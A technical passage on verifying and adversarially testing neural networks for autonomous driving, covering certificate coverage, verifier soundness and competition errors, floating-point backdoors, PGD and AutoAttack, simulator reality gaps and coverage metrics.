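If every input value lies between 0 and 1 and each certificate has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each perturbation set is a cube with sides of 16/255. Sixteen cubes side by side cover the range of one input, so covering two inputs takes 16 × 16 = 256 cubes, and covering d inputs takes 16ᵈ. No arrangement uses fewer cubes. The 16 values 0, 17/255, 34/255 and so on up to 1 are spaced more widely than a cube's side, so if each of the d inputs takes one of these values, no cube contains two of the resulting 16ᵈ points.

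An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so covering its input space at this radius would take 1,048,576 certificates, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering that space would take about 10³⁶⁹⁹ certificates. Certifying all 50,000 training images at the same radius would cover at most one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of it.

One objection is that almost all of this space is noise that no camera will ever record. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If road images varied in only ten ways, and each needed 16 steps, about 10¹² neighbourhoods would cover them.

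But 16 steps is far too few for many kinds of variation. At the radius of the MetaRoom benchmark, covering just the camera positions along the distance a car travels between two frames would take about 46,000 proofs. Ten parameters of this kind would need more than 10⁴⁶. Nobody knows how many dimensions the set of road images has, or what shape it is. The engineer would also need a stored image within 8/255 of every image that could occur, and such a collection would already cover every condition.

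### Whether images leave room for robustness

It is also unclear whether an accurate image classifier can be robust at a useful radius. For example, a classifier might label uniformly random images in the 3,072-dimensional unit cube "bright" or "dark" depending on whether their average value exceeds 0.5. Two such images are typically 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance. But the average of thousands of independent values is almost always very close to 0.5, so 95 per cent of the images lie within 0.57 of the decision boundary. Changing every value by 2.6/255 in the right direction is enough to flip their labels.

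Other boundaries can't do much better. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used a geometric inequality to prove this for every classifier. Take a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. The share of its images that are already misclassified, or that lie within ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, is at least

1 − V·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. For uniformly random images V is 1, and at ε = 1 the share is at least 99.3 per cent.

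The bound weakens as V grows, and V is enormous if a class fills only a tiny part of the cube. For a class confined to one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 47, and the cube's diagonal is only 55. The theorem therefore proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for widely spread distributions, but real images are probably not spread widely enough for it to apply.

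*A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) supports this with measurements of the distances between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual radius of 8/255. There is therefore a classifier that is both accurate and robust at 8/255 on all of these images, and the low certified accuracies reported earlier must come from how networks learn or how verifiers bound their outputs.

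However, this finding covers only tens of thousands of photographs of separate objects. There could be closer pairs among images nobody has collected, such as successive frames of the pedestrian emerging from behind a van.

### Why exact verification can be slow

*Reluplex* proves that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete by encoding logic puzzles as networks. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one rule of a puzzle is that "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" must be true. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 for the only assignment that breaks this rule (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0) and 0 for all others. If the network has one such neuron per rule and outputs 1 minus their sum, its output is 1 only when every rule is satisfied.

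The verifier's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also has to rule out fractions. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A second output sums this expression over all the variables, and the verifier checks whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such program can exist.

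The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how long a particular proof will take. The best tools in the competition use branch and bound, which is a complete method for ReLU networks, although Brau and colleagues write that current work concentrates on incomplete verification because of NP-completeness.

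The number of parameters also does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 32 of its problems. On the much smaller image classifiers with certified training, it solved 38 of 60. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can switch within the perturbation set and how much their switching affects the output.

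The Relusplitter benchmark exploits this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, in the square around (0.5, 0.1), the first neuron of the two-neuron network receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the neuron never switches. Any number z also equals ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − z) + 0.4. Computing z this way in an extra layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged but adds two neurons that switch within the square, at z = 0.4.

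### The barrier for single-neuron bounds

Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are fast because they bound each neuron separately. This also limits what they can prove, even with the best choice of slopes.

In the running example, the sum of the two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), is at most 2 when both inputs range from −1 to 1. Each neuron's input z ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, both neurons equal 1, but the line bounds each at 1.5. No tighter line exists for one neuron considered alone, so every method of this kind gives a bound of 3.

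Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that single-neuron methods can achieve on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Fast verifiers were already close to these bounds, and even the best bounds left most of the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove.

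Splitting neurons into cases overcomes the barrier, but the verifier then has more cases to check. Verifiers can also use cutting planes, which are inequalities that involve several neurons at once. α,β-CROWN uses both methods.

For ℓ2 perturbation sets, bounds can be improved with less computation. Suppose 10,000 values form a vector of length at most 1. Their sum can't exceed 100, but a method that limits each value separately allows 10,000. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a linear bound that accounts for the vector's length and adds only one parameter per layer. They proved that it can be up to √n times tighter for n neurons, and used it on networks with up to 2.47 million parameters. Each certificate still covers only local robustness around one image. The same is true for the two-billion-parameter networks that Hu and colleagues built to have a small Lipschitz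 constant, which avoids the barrier.

### More pixels, smaller changes

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R guarantees that the label stays the same when all d input values change by up to R/√d each. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the usual radius of 1 covers a change of only about 0.66/255 in each. Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2.

If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 12.2 therefore needs a σ of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that many other kinds of noise don't avoid this problem. For a wide class of distributions that add independent noise to each input value, the largest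 ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

The result is less severe than it sounds, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Shrinking the noisy image to 32 × 32 averages 49 pixels into one and reduces the noise to 0.46, the same level that an original 32 × 32 image would need for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. So a higher-resolution camera doesn't make an object harder to certify if the object is still recognisable at that size. But the noise hides the finer detail that a system needs to spot a pedestrian a few pixels tall.

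### What verifiers handled in 2026

The 2026 competition shows what current tools can do with images. The table lists the results of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool.

| Networks | Image size | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
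| CIFAR-100 ResNets, up to 3.8 million parameters | 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic-sign networks, up to 1.8 million parameters | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

VGG-16, a well-known classifier of ordinary photographs, is by far the largest image classifier in the competition. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes, so an engineer can't infer from the perfect score how much disturbance the network withstands.

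Transformers are harder to bound than simpler networks because their attention layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. The benchmark therefore uses two very small vision transformers, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. They classify only 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each problem has an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds. The benchmark excludes images that a simple method could certify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so 123 proofs out of 200 is not a measure of certified accuracy.

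An object detector is closer to what a vehicle needs. YOLO divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. A problem counts as proved if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof rules out some missed objects. As described, it doesn't rule out extra boxes, so a network could meet the condition and still report a pedestrian who isn't there.

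The traffic-sign results are the least encouraging for driving. No tool produced a proof for any of the 45 problems. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, and the best of them reaches 96.45 per cent accuracy on German signs. The problems use five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in steps of the 256-level pixel scale.

All of these images are small. The competition's largest input, in a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million values, which is in the range of a real camera. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of that benchmark's six problems. Finding one input on which a network fails is often feasible at this size, but the competition produced no proof for inputs this large.

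### Proofs about a different network

A verifier analyzes a network as if it computed with real numbers, but a computer runs the network with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed program's outputs.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If the computer calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ and rounds down, it gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary from run to run, so a network may produce slightly different outputs for the same image.

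Careful rounding in the verifier doesn't solve this. Interval arithmetic can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which guarantees that the interval contains the exact answer. If it evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, it correctly returns the interval from 1 to 1. But a deployed program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside the interval. To guarantee that the interval contains the deployed output, the verifier must account for the orders the deployed program can use.

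In practice such differences are usually tiny, and they matter only when a score is very close to the limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes a case where they matter much more, in which someone builds the network to exploit them. A simple version relies on precision. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but in double precision it gives 1. Call the result t and change the two-neuron network to

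f(x₁, x₂) − 10(1 − t).

In exact arithmetic, t is 1, so the added term vanishes and the certificate around (0.5, 0.1) still holds. In single precision, t is 0, and the output at that point is −9.7 instead of 0.3. The computer's arithmetic causes this failure without any unusual input.

An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard worked only if the verifier and the deployed program used different precisions. The newer networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* can also detect the order of operations, so matching precisions is not enough, and they fooled every verifier tested. The paper also cites work in which changing the order of operations caused misclassifications without any tampering.

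The backdoor requires a malicious supplier who knows what hardware the vehicle uses, so a manufacturer that trains its own networks has less reason to worry. But the backdoor still shows that a certificate computed on one computer may not hold on another. A test has an advantage because an engineer can run it on the vehicle's own hardware.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can also be wrong about the real-number network, because they are large programs with bugs. They may even check the wrong property. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version has a formal grammar.

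False proofs are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in its networks where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong.

Simple attacks struggle to find the hidden counterexamples. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems, while SuperSimple's standard gradient attack found none. α,β-CROWN's team designed the benchmark, so the tool's high score is less surprising. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties, all on problems for which α,β-CROWN had a valid counterexample.

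Across the regular track, Ladner and colleagues count these errors:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had no recorded errors. The count combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples, although only a false proof would make an engineer trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one penalty was on a SoundnessBench problem that no tool solved. It was probably for a counterexample that failed the check, since no valid counterexample was available to refute a proof. Without Agate, the errors make up about 0.7 per cent of all definite answers.

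That rate is probably too low, because the scoring catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, answers "holds" without a proof. It samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes with an optimiser, and gives that answer if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them counted as correct. In a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

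On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so a program that always answered "holds" would also have received full marks. The benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be right, but in another benchmark it was penalised on seven of the eight problems that had counterexamples, which is a reason to wait for confirmation.

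The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems and had no penalties. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. A good record on a few thousand problems is evidence of a tool's quality, but it is the same kind of evidence that testing gives about a neural network. PyRAT's developers make a stronger claim, that their tool accounts for rounding errors, but in 2026 they limit this claim to ordinary processors. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as running on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025, and a year later it ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

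### Making proofs checkable

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. In 2026 the competition's organisers used fixed software versions for this, so anyone can repeat the check.

A proof could be almost as easy to check if the verifier wrote it down. For the earlier proof that f never exceeds 0.51 on the square around (0.25, 0.1), the verifier would record its two cases, the formula for f in each, and the resulting limits. A separate checker would then confirm that the two cases cover the square, that the formulas follow from the weights, and that the limits are right. The checker can use exact fractions and be short enough for people to inspect line by line. It would reject a wrong proof even if bugs in the verifier's search had produced it.

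The checker has to go through every case in a proof, and a difficult problem can produce a very large number of cases. Ladner and colleagues say that research on such proofs is growing and that requiring them from every tool is a longer-term goal. In 2026 a "holds" answer still needed no supporting evidence. ACT's developers include a safeguard that needs less computation, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every computed value lies within the claimed bounds. It can expose a faulty bound but can't show that all bounds are right.

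A checker that uses exact fractions still confirms a statement only about the real-number network. A proof about the deployed network would need a margin larger than any rounding error the vehicle's computer could make, whatever order it adds numbers in. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that such guarantees are much harder to compute, and suggests fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, in which the computer stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a small fixed step. Sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition as long as they stay within the available range, and the rounding error has a known limit. A manufacturer that used this arithmetic in the vehicle could then verify the same calculation that the vehicle performs.

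## Adversarial testing: what a search for failures shows

Finding a counterexample is an optimisation problem, in which a program keeps changing an input to make the output worse.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the output gets closer to violating the requirement. At each step, the program computes the gradient ∇L, which lists how steeply L rises with each input value. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give an update equivalent to

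xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Each input value moves by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip function projects it back to the nearest limit. The search often starts at a random point in the set and may take hundreds of steps.

The two-neuron network fails when f is 0 or less, so L can be −f. Near the training point (0.5, 0.1), f equals 0.5 − 2x₂. Raising x₂ therefore lowers f, while changing x₁ has no effect. Starting from the training point with α = 0.08, the search leaves x₁ at 0.5 and changes x₂ as follows:

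| Step | x₂ (ε = 0.2) | f (ε = 0.2) | x₂ (ε = 0.1) | f (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With ε = 0.2, the search finds a failure at the second step. The third step would take x₂ to 0.34, but the projection returns it to 0.3, where f is −0.1.

With ε = 0.1, the search stops at (0.5, 0.2) and finds no failure. The linear bounds computed earlier prove that none exists, since f is at least 0.1 throughout the square. But PGD would also find no failure if one existed and the search got stuck before reaching it.

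### When the search is too weak

A small change to the two-neuron network can make the search get stuck. Suppose an engineer rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing it to the network. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at (0.5, 0.1). With ε = 0.2, it finds no failure, although the output at (0.5, 0.3) is still −0.1.

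*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this problem and a way around it. The attacker applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. PGD can then follow the original slopes, and it finds the failure in two steps.

A valid counterexample proves that the network is not robust at that input, however the attacker found it. How much a failed search shows depends on how thorough it was, and researchers have often overestimated how thorough theirs were. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference whose robustness to attackers with full access to the network had been claimed but not proved. Seven of them relied on gradients being unusable for finding attacks. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training,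 which doesn't rely on this effect, held up better, keeping 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Some results are warning signs of a weak search. For example, random sampling may find failures that the gradient search missed, or an attack may fail on some images even when it can change them without limit. Researchers began to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list does not catch every weak search.

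By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. One common mistake in the designers' own tests was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. These failures show that testing by a defence's own designers was poor evidence of robustness, even when they used adaptive attacks. They don't show that every defence of the time would have failed, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety, not at random.

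### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that an automatic test could still find many failures. Their tool, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and continue from the best point found so far. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability that the network assigns to the right label. If the network's scores are very large, the computer rounds this probability to 1 and the gradient to 0. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any predicted label. The other version therefore uses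 a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so that any such factor cancels. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3 per cent standard accuracy, the cross-entropy version reduced accuracy only to 79.7 per cent, while the other version reduced it to 41.2 per cent.

Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

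Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. On one MNIST network, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero.

The k-winners-take-all defence, which Tramèr and colleagues also defeated, shows why several attacks are better than one. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many neurons on or off, and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. FAB found no failures, leaving accuracy at 79.28 per cent. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44 per cent, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50 per cent. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 52.4 per cent.

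Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every failure. It is now commonly used, but not always in the same way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it with another attack on the full test set, while *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, because another attack may find more failures (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that published robust networks for CIFAR-10 keep between 27 and 64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

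### The bracket between attack and proof

Robust accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust, lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can't be higher than robust accuracy, because each certificate rules out counterexamples for its image. Accuracy under attack can't be lower, because each successful attack supplies a counterexample.

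*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the upper limit from AutoAttack and the lower limit from α,β-CROWN for networks with certified training, at the same ℓ∞ radius.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
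| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The network misclassified 2,079 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without any attack. For perturbations of up to 2/255, AutoAttack found counterexamples for another 1,082 images, and the verifier proved robustness for 6,508. The remaining 331 have neither a counterexample nor a proof. A stronger attack might find counterexamples for some of them, and a verifier with more time might certify others.

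The gap is much wider for networks with ordinary adversarial training. Melis and colleagues used such a network, which they call a teacher, to help train each certified network. The CIFAR-10 teacher for ε = 2/255 kept 72.41 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues therefore give the teacher's certified accuracy as about zero, but ten images are too few to establish this. A verifier that could certify one image in five would still fail on all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

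The teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks. AutoAttack can have missed counterexamples for at most 3.31 per cent of the images on the certified network, so its figure for the teacher could be just as accurate. But certified training may make networks easier to attack reliably, and nobody has a proof of the teacher's robustness. The figures settle the comparison only on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the teacher's accuracy under attack is 93.83 per cent, slightly below the certified network's certified accuracy of 93.98 per cent. The certified network is therefore provably more robust on that test set.

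Better verifiers can raise the lower bound on robust accuracy, and better attacks can reduce the upper bound. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares verifiers on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Interval bounds certified 0.72 per cent of the test images, a combination of intervals and CROWN certified 30.92 per cent, and a complete verifier certified 64.21 per cent. Croce and Hein tested attacks on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32 per cent. Its designers had reported 96.38 per cent accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96 per cent, leaving a gap of 0.64 points between the bounds.

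Like the certificates, the whole bracket applies only to the neighbourhoods of test images.

### Searching over operating conditions

PGD can search anywhere inside the ODD, not only near a data point. On the two-neuron network, such a search raises x₂ until x₂ passes x₁, then raises both and ends at (1, 1). There f is −1.5, the lowest value in the ODD, so the search has found a severe failure far from the only training point.

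Researchers test camera-based driving systems by searching over a simulator's settings, such as the weather, the time of day and the positions of other vehicles, because changing pixels freely would produce noise that no camera could record. The simulator renders the images, the system drives, and a score such as the smallest distance to another car measures how close it came to failing. In *SimFusion* (2026), for example, the settings include the number of lanes (two to five), the number of other vehicles (two to four) and their starting positions. Most driving simulators don't provide gradients, so the optimiser must rely on the scores alone, much as Square Attack does. Other test generators use a coverage metric to choose the next input.

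*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses near misses to guide the search. Its tool, Foresee, runs a scenario in the CARLA simulator and forecasts the states the car could reach next. If the forecast indicates a near miss, Foresee makes small changes to the scenario around that moment and runs it again. It found 128.70 per cent more failures than random testing and was 2.49 times as fast. Compared with an existing failure predictor, it found 38.09 per cent more failures and was 1.42 times as fast. These figures measure how well Foresee finds failures, not how often the car would fail in traffic, because the tool concentrates on situations where failures are likely.

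Even a large number of simulations covers few of the possible combinations of settings. Seven settings with only four values each give 16,384 combinations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 simulated scenarios in one set of experiments and 1,056 in another, each with its own combination of environmental or adversarial conditions. Perception was robust in a significant portion of these scenarios. It also got worse in a limited set of tests with a physical vehicle, as expected from the simulations.

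This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers also used the physical tests to calibrate the simulation, so the tests were not an independent check. A similar overall decline in performance also doesn't show that any particular simulated failure would happen on a road.

### Whether simulated failures recur in reality

A search in a simulator may miss real failures if the simulated fog is easier to see through than real fog, and it reports failures that would never happen if the fog is harder to see through. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors false confidence and false alarms. It reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, only 61 of which used more than one kind of measure from a list that covers sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.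 Studies that show a simulator's images look realistic therefore often don't show that the car behaves the same way in simulation as in reality.

*S2R-Bench* (2025) compares simulated bad conditions with real recordings. For one combination of radar and camera, the detection score was 12 per cent lower in simulated light snow than in real light snow, so testing in the simulation would tend to raise false alarms. For another combination in a simulated tunnel, the score was 1.5 per cent higher than on real data by one measure and 5.4 per cent lower by another, so the same simulation can seem too easy or too hard depending on the measure.

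The most direct check is to repeat the same tests with a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran hundreds of matched tests with a small-scale car on indoor tracks, with the same road layouts and obstacles in each setting. They compared four arrangements:

- Pure simulation
- A real car whose driving system receives simulated camera images
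- A real car whose camera images have simulated obstacles added to them
- Fully real tests

Only the setup with simulated obstacles in real images reproduced the failures from the fully real tests. Differences in what the sensors recorded changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. That is a problem for searches over weather and light, which depend on realistic images. But the study used one small car indoors, so it can't show how often simulated failures recur with full-sized cars on public roads.

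*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports a similar problem. Engineers who took part said that a simulation may be good enough for testing planning or control but not perception.

Some researchers use several simulators to filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but it may also discard a real failure that only the most realistic of the three can reproduce. It also can't detect errors that all three share, such as drawing wet tarmac too dull.

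Even within one simulator, a failure may not repeat, whereas a pixel-level counterexample gives the same output on every run, apart from rounding. CARLA runs on a game engine built for smooth graphics, and Ghalan and colleagues had to fix its time step, apply each steering command at exactly the right moment and switch off background texture loading to make their laps repeatable. Without such precautions, a crash found by a search could be due to chance variation in timing.

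### Conditions that a proof cannot yet cover

A search has one large advantage for conditions missing from the training data, which is that it requires a way to produce examples of a condition but not a mathematical description of every example. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave rain out of their proofs, but a tester would only have to produce rain and drive the same cars in it.

Network size also limits a search much less than it limits verification. Ghalan and colleagues trained small steering networks to imitate larger ones and verified only the small copies. A search can run directly on the larger network, or on a whole driving system with its perception, planning and control software. Naziri and Stocco tested both single-network and modular systems with such searches. These tests can expose failures in which each component stays within its own limits but the components' combined errors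 take the car out of its lane.

For the motorway system, a search could vary the darkness, the water on the road and the distance to a lorry ahead. If the car leaves its lane in a simulation, the engineers can try to reproduce the failure on a test track with a real lorry and a wet surface. A reproduced failure refutes the claim that the system works throughout its ODD, even though nobody has a formula that describes how spray affects the camera images.

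After a search finds a failure, developers usually add similar scenes to the training data and search again. If the same search then finds no failures, this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the system may have learned to handle only the scenes that search produces. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem with adversarial training, where networks trained on a weak attack still failed against stronger ones. A different kind of search would better indicate whether the retrained system can now handle spray.

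## Coverage metrics: what it means to have tested enough

When a search stops finding failures, engineers must decide whether they have tested enough. A coverage metric helps them decide by measuring the share of items on a list that their tests have exercised. The items can be parts of the network or conditions in the operational design domain.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose a conventional program sets a car's following distance, with one block of code for dry roads and another for wet ones. If every test uses a dry road, the wet-road block never runs, so no test can reveal a mistake in it. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that have occurred in testing, which here would be 50 per cent. The engineer can see which outcome is missing and add a wet-road test.

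Aviation standards require a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for the most critical software. It applies to decisions that combine several conditions, such as "if the road is wet and it is dark, slow down". For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Three cases are enough in this example: wet and dark, dry and dark, and wet and light.

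Tests with full coverage can still miss errors. A statement that divides by the distance to the car ahead works at every distance except 0, so a test at 20 metres covers it without finding the fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared many test suites for Java programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect faults. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct, though low coverage is a clear warning that it hasn't been tested enough.

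### Counting neurons

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. A single test can run every statement. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The threshold t is 0 or a small positive number. On the two-neuron network with t = 0, the single test (0.5, 0.1) passes and activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. Both neurons are also active at (0.5, 0.3), where the network fails.

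*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced finer criteria. Most of them depend on each neuron's training range, the interval between its lowest and highest outputs on the training data. In the table, N is the number of neurons.

| Criterion | Counting rule |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each training range into k equal sections and count the sections that tests reach, out of kN |
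| Neuron boundary coverage | Count each neuron once if a test takes it above its training range and once if a test takes it below, out of 2N |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Count the neurons that a test takes above their training range, out of N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Count the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on some test, out of N |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Count the different combinations of top-k neurons that the tests produce |

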